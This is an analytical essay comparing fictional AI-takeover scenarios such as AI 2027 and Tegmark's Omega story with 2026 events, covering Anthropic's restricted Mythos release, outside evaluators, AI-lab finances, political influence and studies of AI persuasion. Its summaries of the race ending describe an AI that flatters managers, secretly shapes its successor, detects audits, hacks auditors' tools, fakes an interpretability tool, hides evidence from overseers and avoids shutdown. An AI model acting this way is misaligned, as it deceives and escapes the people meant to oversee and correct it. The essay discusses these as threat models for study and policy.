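In a real case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stayed secret for about a month after staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours checking the model for signs of misalignment, its first such check before in-house use, according to hugobowne's notes on the model's system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model). The model's existence leaked by accident on 26 March, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), and Anthropic announced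 it on 7 April, six weeks after staff began using it.

OpenBrain tells the public nothing about Agent-2, but Anthropic published a great deal about Mythos, a model that most people could not use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap in scores" over its earlier models. Mythos was so good at finding security holes in software that Anthropic decided not to sell it generally, and instead gave it to organisations that could fix the holes. *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. Google and Microsoft develop AI models of their own, so some of Anthropic's competitors could use Mythos months before the public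 could.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the restriction was justified because Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and software makers needed time to repair them. OpenBrain mostly uses the danger as an excuse to keep a useful research tool to itself. Anthropic's restriction, by contrast, gave defenders a head start, and the company evidently wanted many of them to use the model.

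However, Anthropic alone decided to limit Mythos's release. hugobowne notes that the company did so because of the model's hacking ability, and that its safety policy did not require this. In *White House working group on AI*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, Hardin (2026) objects that Mythos could have wreaked havoc and that "Anthropic simply chose not to release it broadly." The institute wanted the government to test such models before release. A less careful company with the same model could have sold it to everyone or kept it secret.

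The lead was also shorter than Anthropic apparently expected. AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* reports that Anthropic's team thought competing labs would need 6 to 18 months to catch up. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos at cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a long simulated attack on a company's network, although the network had no active defences. On 13 May, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use GPT-5.5. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

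That was five weeks after the announcement and eleven weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos. The comparison covers only hacking, and OpenAI may have been ahead or behind in other areas. But according to The Decoder, the institute regards hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, so any company whose models are improving generally will probably get it too.

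Britain's experience was almost the opposite of its role in *AI 2027*. By the time Schneier wrote, the British institute had run its own tests of Mythos, but most people in Britain could not use it.

Anthropic released a version of the next model to the public on 9 June, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site that tracks the Mythos models. This version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block dangerous work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners got the other version, Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The public had waited fifteen weeks from the first in-house use of Mythos Preview, compared with six months between Agent-2 and Agent-3-mini.

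Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows how the gap has changed since then. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries before launching Mythos 5. Mythos 5 later became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government approved. The latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes differences in their scores to Fable's safeguards. The public can therefore use much the same model as vetted security teams, with some abilities blocked.

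This comparison leaves out any newer model that Anthropic's own researchers may be using, which would matter most for the internal lead. *AI 2027* warns that the public is already months behind and that the gap will grow. The Mythos case supports the first claim. It also suggests that a developer could stay silent for as long as OpenBrain does only if its rivals were weaker than Anthropic's were in 2026. The scenario of a three-company race seems closer to what happened.

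### Outsiders inside the companies

A newer check on secrecy is to let independent researchers work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay.

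This access changes what outsiders conclude. In its October review of an Anthropic risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Six METR employees in OpenBrain's silo would have mattered a good deal, because OpenBrain would not have paid their salaries and could not have fired them for being likely whistleblowers. But it could perhaps have ended the arrangement or kept Agent-4 outside the agreed scope.

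Outside audits may also come too late. In the scenario about the CEO, rival companies suspect hidden loyalties in early 2028 and persuade the government to let their AIs audit Agent-5. The audit finds nothing, because Agent-5 can detect when it is being tested and can hack the auditors' tools. AI Futures therefore wants transparency measures in place before models can hide their goals.

American law requires less than these voluntary arrangements provide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a disclosure rule for in-house models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must also send regular summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no right to see the summaries. Developers don't have to publish a report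 on a particular model until they make it available to others, so OpenBrain could comply without publishing anything specific about Agent-2.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies write a system card before a powerful model goes into internal use, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. SB 53 doesn't require one. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company's periodic risk reports cover unreleased models only if the company itself decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

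SB 53 also bars companies from punishing employees responsible for handling serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law would probably not protect the OpenBrain employee who gave the memo to the *New York Times*, because it doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

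## Turning the lead into money and industry

A developer that hides its best model still has to sell something to make money. In *Life 3.0*, the Omegas hide their AI and sell what it makes. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sells a weaker AI than the one it uses internally, and investors fund it based on what they expect it to build next. Apollo Research is concerned about a company that uses its AI mostly internally, so that outsiders don't notice how powerful the company has become.

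### The Omega Team's hidden business empire

In Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, an excerpt from Tegmark's book, the Omegas start earning money on Mechanical Turk on the first evening. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team spends the proceeds on renting more computers. Its money therefore doubles every eight hours, an eightfold gain each day, until the supply of tasks runs short.

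The team then looks for a bigger market. New rules on derivatives make the stock market less attractive, and the Omegas expect to earn more from their own products. Computer games look like the best option. The team estimates that Prometheus could make a hit game in a day with $1 million of computing, and that the game might bring in $250 million within a week. Their money would then double eight times in eight days, growing about 3% an hour.

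A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of selling games. The Mechanical Turk programs run inside a sealed, simulated computer that takes in one file, puts out another and then wipes its memory. A game needs full use of the player's machine, and nobody on the team understands Prometheus's code well enough to be sure a game wouldn't spread copies of itself online. The same fear keeps them from selling other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

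They settle on films, which are valuable and purely digital, and which they don't expect to help Prometheus escape. On Sunday night, two days after the launch, they watch its first animated feature, which took most of that day's $1 million to make. The following Friday they open a streaming site, with the first episode of each series free and the rest at 49 cents. As cover, the company hires real screenwriters and claims to buy its shows from small producers in places like Yakutsk, where few journalists would go to check. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months.

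The Omegas turn next to technology. They won't let Prometheus control robots directly, so they hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports that Prometheus has written. Each group believes the reports come from colleagues elsewhere. Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, so progress depends on how quickly people can learn them and build things. Within two years the engineers make the best computer hardware in the world, which the Omegas keep for Prometheus. They sell a better battery, a cheap solar panel and a cancer drug through companies whose ownership their lawyers disguise. Over the following years their robots replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries.

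The profits also buy political support. The companies hire people for community projects, often the same people who lost their jobs to the robots, and give generously to local politicians. Their free news channels, which deliberately lose money, win viewers' trust and drive competitors to sell their businesses. After about two years, the channels begin to promote a programme of seven slogans, including tax cuts, military spending cuts and open borders. Most of these policies weaken national governments. Parties that adopt the programme win landslides with candidates Prometheus has picked. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of the world earned about 4% of global income, so a modest share of the profits is enough to win over billions of voters. The companies' joint charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, ends up with a bigger budget than all governments combined and gradually becomes a world government.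 Coups and uprisings overthrow the few dictators who refuse to be bought.

The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded by the start of the story. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on his blog, he points out that Prometheus becomes superhuman within hours without vast hardware or large records of how people did the tasks before, while no other team is remotely close. Technology has mostly improved gradually, and leading teams have usually had modest leads. He also doubts that a machine could first become generally intelligent and then learn film-making in a weekend, because people mostly learn particular skills and are bad at applying them to new problems. He accepts that a team with a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead, but we learn little from that about how likely anyone is to find one.

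Developments since then have mostly supported Hanson on hardware and rivals. Prometheus runs in one room, whereas OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and a competitor matched Anthropic's Mythos at hacking five weeks after Mythos was announced. He looks less right about general skills, since a single model can now write code, translate and answer questions in dozens of subjects. But it learned these skills from enormous amounts of data, which the Omegas didn't need.

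The secrecy of the business is harder to believe than its profits. The Omegas rent their computers from Amazon and earn money through its marketplace, yet Amazon notices nothing. A media company that size would also face auditors, tax inspectors and suspicious competitors. In Tegmark's story, people do speculate that the company has strong AI, and the Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign that uses a small part of their revenue.

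### OpenBrain's factories

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes money by selling cheaper versions of its models. In late 2026 it sells Agent-1-mini at a tenth of the cost of Agent-1. In July 2027 it sells Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 but is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Startups promise to use it to automate almost every office profession.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is valued at $10 trillion by February 2028. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, puts the leading company's 2027 revenue at $140 billion, so the valuation is about 70 times that revenue. OpenBrain uses its shares to buy factories. Half a percent of the company is worth $50 billion, and the factory owners want a stake in the business anyway. OpenBrain also has the government's backing.

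The scenario bases its estimate of robot production on the American car industry, which builds about a million cars a month. OpenBrain buys a tenth of the car factories and converts them to make robots. If a factory can make one robot for each car it used to make, that gives 100,000 robots a month. The scenario then projects a million a month by the middle of the year, counting humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and specialised factory equipment.

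If production rises from 100,000 robots a month to a million between February and the end of June, it doubles about every six weeks. At one robot per car, a million a month would also take every car factory in the United States. So OpenBrain must convert far more than the first tenth of those factories, make robots that are much easier to build than cars, or put up new factories very quickly. The scenario leaves this open. In the race ending, production reaches a million a month only at the end of 2028, which seems an easier target.

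The AI Futures Project models its scenario's industrial conversion on the Second World War, when the United States switched car plants to making aircraft and tanks. In the scenario, OpenBrain's conversion goes about five times faster because its AIs talk to every supplier and watch every worker through a camera, explaining which part to fit where. The project also cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. It is very sceptical of the remark, and writes that it would otherwise have forecast faster growth.

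Much of the work happens in special economic zones, where the government waives the usual rules and an AI plans production. In the race ending, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in these zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Some factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most make equipment for more factories. By late 2029 the zones are so crowded that governments around the world open new ones.

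How fast this economy grows depends on its doubling time, the time it takes to produce as much again as it already has. The scenario assumes about a year for a robot economy that had to supply itself. Buying from the ordinary economy makes it faster at first. The authors compare several things that grow:

| What grows | Time to double |
|---|---|
| The world economy today | About 20 years |
| The fastest-growing countries, such as China | Sometimes under 10 years |
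| A car factory, producing its own weight in cars | Under a year |
| Plants and insects | Sometimes weeks |
| An imagined engineered alga that covers the oceans | Half a day |

The car-factory figure comes from a rough calculation. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor. If it weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, which it surely doesn't, it would weigh about 600,000 tons. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in cars in less than five months.

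However, a car factory mostly assembles parts that others make. An economy that copied itself would also have to copy the steelworks, battery plants, chip factories, mines and power stations, which add to the weight that has to be reproduced. The comparison shows that a doubling time of about a year isn't absurd, but not that it is likely. The scenario describes the matter as hard to predict. It has growth speeding up overall by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or thirtyfold, over a few years, which would cut the doubling time from 20 years to about seven and a half months.

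The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against timetables like this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because workplaces, habits and laws have to change. Their main example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for decades, until owners rebuilt their plants around electric motors instead of putting one big motor where the steam engine had been. On this view, OpenBrain could have superb robot designs in February 2028 and still wait many years for them to change the economy.

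*AI 2027* partly answers this objection. The zones suspend the rules, and an AI that instructs each worker step by step removes much of the need for people to learn. Neither does much to shorten the time it takes concrete to set or machine tools to be made. Even in the race ending, where a superintelligence advises the government, new medicines move through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the scenario's dates than to the idea that a robot economy could grow quickly once companies had built one.

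### Growth behind closed doors

Stix and colleagues describe a route that outsiders would see much less of. They warn that an intelligence explosion inside a company could lead to "unconstrained and undetected power accumulation", which might disrupt democracy gradually or all at once. The route begins with the research loop, which gives the leading company more reason to keep its best systems for itself. Some models might then never be used outside the company.

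In this scenario, outsiders could no longer judge an AI company well by its products, as they usually do, because it could be selling last year's model while this year's does the work of thousands of researchers. The company could use the newer model to design chips or develop products in other industries while its staff numbers and published models looked much as before.

The claim that a company could do this undetected is the weak point. Better research doesn't pay for chips, so at some stage the company has to sell something or raise money, and both leave records. The Omegas needed shell companies and invented suppliers to hide theirs. A modern AI company would also struggle to hide its data centres. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which is the output of several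 large power stations. Outsiders could easily miss how much more a company gets out of the same chips after its algorithms improve, so a regulator who knew roughly how much the company spends could still badly underestimate what it can do.

Stix and colleagues recommend written rules on who may use the strongest internal models and for what, with a board and a team inside the company to enforce them. They also suggest that companies could tell the government about their internal models in exchange for access to energy and help with security. The board would do little good if the company's leaders were the ones gathering power, so the information that reaches the government probably matters more.

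### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A company or country with a large enough economic lead might not need to use force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country leading in AI could grow to produce almost all of the world's output, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

With ordinary growth it couldn't. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 2% a year, it stays eight times the size. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which make more output, and the growth rate itself rises. Forethought illustrates this with a curve on which output at time *t* is

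*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Output reaches infinity at *t* = 1 / (*k* *Y*₀). No real economy would get there, but the formula shows how the gap between two economies widens. If one country starts at half the size of another, it will have only doubled, to the larger country's starting size, when the larger country's output reaches infinity.

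Trade complicates this picture. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share if it leads on AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now one to three. An eightfold increase would make it eight to three, and the United States would then produce about 73% of world output.

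The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws the same historical parallel. The Trump administration wants the United States to dominate AI, partly by exporting the technology.

Exports are a problem for the argument, though, because countries that are behind can copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on American training methods. AI companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI would earn most by, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. The leading country would have to stop its own companies from making many of these sales, which would reduce its income.

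Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. In another version, a small group seizes control of the country first and then forces its businesses to cooperate. A lead in output could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

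A single company would find it harder. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all of the world's thinking power, but it would still need machines, buildings and vehicles, and other people own about $400 trillion worth of those. Even $1 trillion a year would not buy enough, so the company would have to own physical capital that builds more of itself before a competitor catches up.

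Forethought gives the company $1 trillion of such capital and nine months. Doubling once a month turns $1 trillion into $512 trillion, which is enough. With the one-year doubling time that Forethought expects soon after AGI, and that *AI 2027* assumes for a robot economy on its own, the same growth takes nearly nine years. *AI 2027*'s overall growth figure implies a doubling time of seven and a half months, which still means more than five years. The AI monopoly would have to last that long, and the government would have to let a private company build enough industry to arm itself.

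Whether a company could outgrow the world depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Forethought first wrote that it would bet against monthly doubling straight after AGI. It later added that the better comparison is with the much stronger AI a company would have at the end of an intelligence explosion, and that this makes the outcome more plausible, but it still describes it as unlikely. A company has one advantage over a country, because it can more easily refuse sales that would help its competitors.

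*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides the growth of AI-run industry into three phases: AI directing human workers, then machines that can build copies of themselves, then manufacturing with atomic precision. OpenBrain's factories are in the first phase in the spring of 2028, with people still fitting the parts. Monthly doubling almost certainly belongs to a later phase. If so, a company would have to keep its lead through the whole first phase before the fastest growth began.

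### Can a company afford to keep its best model?

All of these routes cost a lot at the start, and a company that keeps its best model in-house gives up the income from selling it. The table compares the forecasts in *AI 2027* and its *Compute Forecast* with real figures.

| | Forecast for the leading company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | OpenAI: $13.1 billion |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $16 billion | OpenAI: about $17 billion |
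| Revenue, 2026 | $35 billion in the story, $45 billion in the supplement | Anthropic: about $33 billion in nine months |
| Computing costs, 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI: $50 billion planned |

The figure for OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes from VKTR. The computing figures come from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported by Epoch AI. He expected spending in 2026 to be triple that of 2025. The forecasters modeled OpenBrain on OpenAI, and their forecasts for 2025 were very close.

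The scenarios' revenue forecasts for 2026 were probably too cautious. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), which draws on a securities filing. The article's quarterly growth rates imply about $33 billion for the first three quarters, so the year's total will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only the share it keeps, as Sacra explains.

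Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. That is some evidence against the idea that adoption is always slow, at least for software that customers can start using the same day. Revenue growth doesn't show how quickly anyone could convert a car factory.

Despite their revenue, these companies still depend on investors. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 and spent more on research than it made in sales. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025 and that it expected more than $280 billion in 2030. Muppidi and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, found that the company had raised its five-year sales forecast by about 27% and had also raised its forecast of cash losses. According to The Decoder, it expected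 to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, and to stop losing cash only in 2030. Anthropic is closer to covering its costs. It made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, but it has also promised to spend about $895 billion in future, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

Companies in this position can't stop selling AI, but they may not have to, since OpenBrain keeps selling it. In the *Compute Forecast*, the share of the leading company's chips that serves customers falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% at the end of 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 6% to 35%. The company has nearly four times as many chips by then, so the number serving customers rises from the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s to nearly 2 million. OpenBrain earns three times as much in 2027 as in 2026 while keeping its strongest models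 in-house.

Anthropic held back its best model, Mythos Preview, for a short time in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was still more than double the previous quarter's because it had other good models to sell. So a company can hold back its best model for a few months without obvious harm to its sales. Holding it back for a year would be more likely to hurt sales if a competitor's public model were better than the company's second best. OpenBrain can answer its rivals with Agent-3-mini only because it is so far ahead.

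Investors might also pay for a model that customers can't use. Forethought suggests that a company with far better private demonstrations could attract most of the available money and use it to buy up chips. Its spending would then depend less on its sales, but it would have to show its secret model to potential investors, some of whom would probably also hold shares in its competitors.

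## Turning the lead into political influence

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is unpopular but avoids most of the political trouble that would normally follow. When it puts Agent-3-mini on sale in July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove, though investors don't mind. By October, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. OpenBrain escapes most of the consequences at first because the president is on its side, and later because officials depend on its AI for advice. Its AI also tries to shift public opinion, but mostly near the end of the story, when the company already has most of what it wants.

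### Access to the president

In AI 2027, the Defense Department starts hiring OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but the department's procurement rules slow the process. When OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and other officials in February 2027, they are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

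Someone at the White House suggests nationalising OpenBrain. The president's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, tell him that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He settles for stricter security requirements in the company's contract.

In "AI 2027", OpenBrain's American rivals see by July that they are losing and ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. Most voters would probably agree, but the president refuses because he thinks the country will lose to China if OpenBrain slows down. The White House instead offers the public job training and unemployment insurance and points to the booming stock market. In the scenario's race ending, China's leader offers large concessions in November in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he nods.

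OpenBrain gains influence by telling the president early and having something he wants, which doesn't take a clever AI. But its access has limits. After the October leak, the White House considers replacing the CEO and backs off only because employees protest. It then puts its own people alongside the company's leaders on the Oversight Committee.

Real AI companies took different sides in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million behind it. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta set up its own super PACs.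 These opening sums don't show who got their way. But in AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals ask for regulation only once they are losing, whereas Anthropic paid to promote regulation while it was one of the leaders. If the leading company wants rules, the scenario's July 2027 argument over regulation would go differently, although a leader might also like rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

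### Advice

OpenBrain takes its AI's advice before the government does. From June 2027, Agent-3 suggests how to allocate the company's resources and how to handle Washington. Managers doubt it at first, then defer to it more as its short-term suggestions turn out well. It also flatters them, which makes it less useful for decisions that are hard to evaluate. Having come to trust Agent-3 on questions where they can check the answer, managers may well trust it on questions where they can't.

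In the race ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By November Agent-5 has read the company's email and Slack messages, and it is better at office politics than any group of people. It knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop it and makes sure none appears. Once senior officials get access in December, almost all of them talk to it for hours every day, often by video call with a charming avatar. The few who refuse lose out to rivals who use it.

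Agent-5 then trades favours. It might tell an official that a certain senator is interested in something and could support the official's plans in return. It plays down arguments that go against its interests. It could plausibly launch a coup by this point, but people might still switch it off, so it prefers to work through the existing political system.

A minister who gets better and faster briefings from an AI has a good reason to keep using it, and giving it up would mean falling behind colleagues who kept it. When officials each make this sensible choice, one AI ends up advising most of the government.

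In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the AI's advice is honest, as far as anyone can tell, but officials depend on it almost as much as in the race ending. By February 2028 the CEO runs most of his decisions past a model called Safer-3, and the president consults it on foreign policy. Its 400,000 copies run at 75 times human speed and prepare reports on the hundred questions most likely to come next. It draws up three strategies on China for the president to choose from: do nothing and fall behind, race for an overwhelming advantage at the risk of nuclear war, or make a deal. He chooses to race.

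### The 2028 election

In March 2028 the vice president is running for president and trailing badly. Most voters want AI development to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%. He campaigns on the claim that the administration prevented OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence, but the administration is helping the company build something close to that.

Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, so the Oversight Committee has to decide who may use it. Committee members support different candidates, and none of them can get its help secretly, because every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with it. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, since that benefits the public as well as the government. Others reply that this argument applies to any candidate. The committee gives both major parties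 equal access, partly out of principle and partly because somebody would probably blow the whistle otherwise.

Equal access to the AI still favours the vice president, because both candidates can have it write speeches but only the government can use its advice to govern. By the autumn, the administration has released more information and the AIs have negotiated a popular treaty with China. AI also manages the economic transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs to it. The opposing candidate wants Congress to control the AIs, and the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow. By September the vice president has a five-point lead, and in November he wins easily.

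Voters have also been talking to the AI themselves. In May the company releases a smaller version of the superintelligent Safer-4, with undisclosed instructions to improve public opinion of AI. *AI 2027* doesn't connect this to the election result. But fear of AI was the vice president's biggest problem, and a popular assistant that reassures people about AI would help the incumbent's party more than its opponent, regardless of the committee's rules on campaign advice. Mass persuasion is much more important in Tegmark's fable, where the Omegas win elections through news channels they control.

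### Would an ordinary lobbyist be enough?

In an appendix to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the race ending would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. They don't claim that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything, but they expect Agent-5 to be far better than the best human, so they consider their story cautious on this point.

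The claim is convincing for the autumn of 2027. Before Agent-5 exists, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its members believe they have fixed the safety problem, nothing terrible has happened, and China is only a few months behind, so a competent lobbyist mostly has to agree with them.

The comparison to a lobbyist is less convincing later in AI 2027. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test and then wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. No lobbyist could do that engineering. American generals hand more control to Agent-5 partly because it convinces them that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing, so Agent-5 also has help from the other side. Agent-5 can also be in every important office at once and remember what everyone wants, which a lobbyist can't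 do.

By 2030 in the race ending of AI 2027, the AI needs permission to build factories in places where people live, and it gets this easily because it has captured the government and the media. Even suspicious people often soften after long conversations with Agent-5 because it is so lovable and wise. An ordinary lobbyist would have trouble getting that permission or winning those people over. The ending could unfold for a while without superhuman charm, but it depends on an AI that is superhuman at research, runs in huge numbers and works for a president who has already made up his mind about China.

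### How well AI persuades so far

Researchers can test persuasion much more easily than access, because they can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

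The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points further than the control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Model size affected persuasion less than later training did. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. When a second model chose the most persuasive of at least twelve replies each time, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A company with secret training methods could therefore have an advantage in persuasion, but weaker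 groups could catch up with fewer resources than they would need in AI research.

Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but this made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Opinions about candidates move less than opinions about policies. In a December 2025 *Nature* study by Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The effects in Canada and Poland were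 larger. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear (Nature Asia, 2025). OpenBrain's customers don't know that its AI is trying to persuade them, which could make them easier to persuade or less interested in talking about AI at all.

Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily make them act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, but the versions of the AI that changed the most minds didn't get the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so this kind of AI may be more useful for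 getting supporters to act than for winning over opponents.

Experts are less persuasive than AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all four chatbots in an August 2025 experiment beat human persuasion on immigration. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to help the humans perform well by offering cash prizes of up to £1,000 and paying the debaters to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table shows how much each group shifted people's agreement, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI shifted it.

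| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's extra effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching against the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate test, people could donate some of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person, and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

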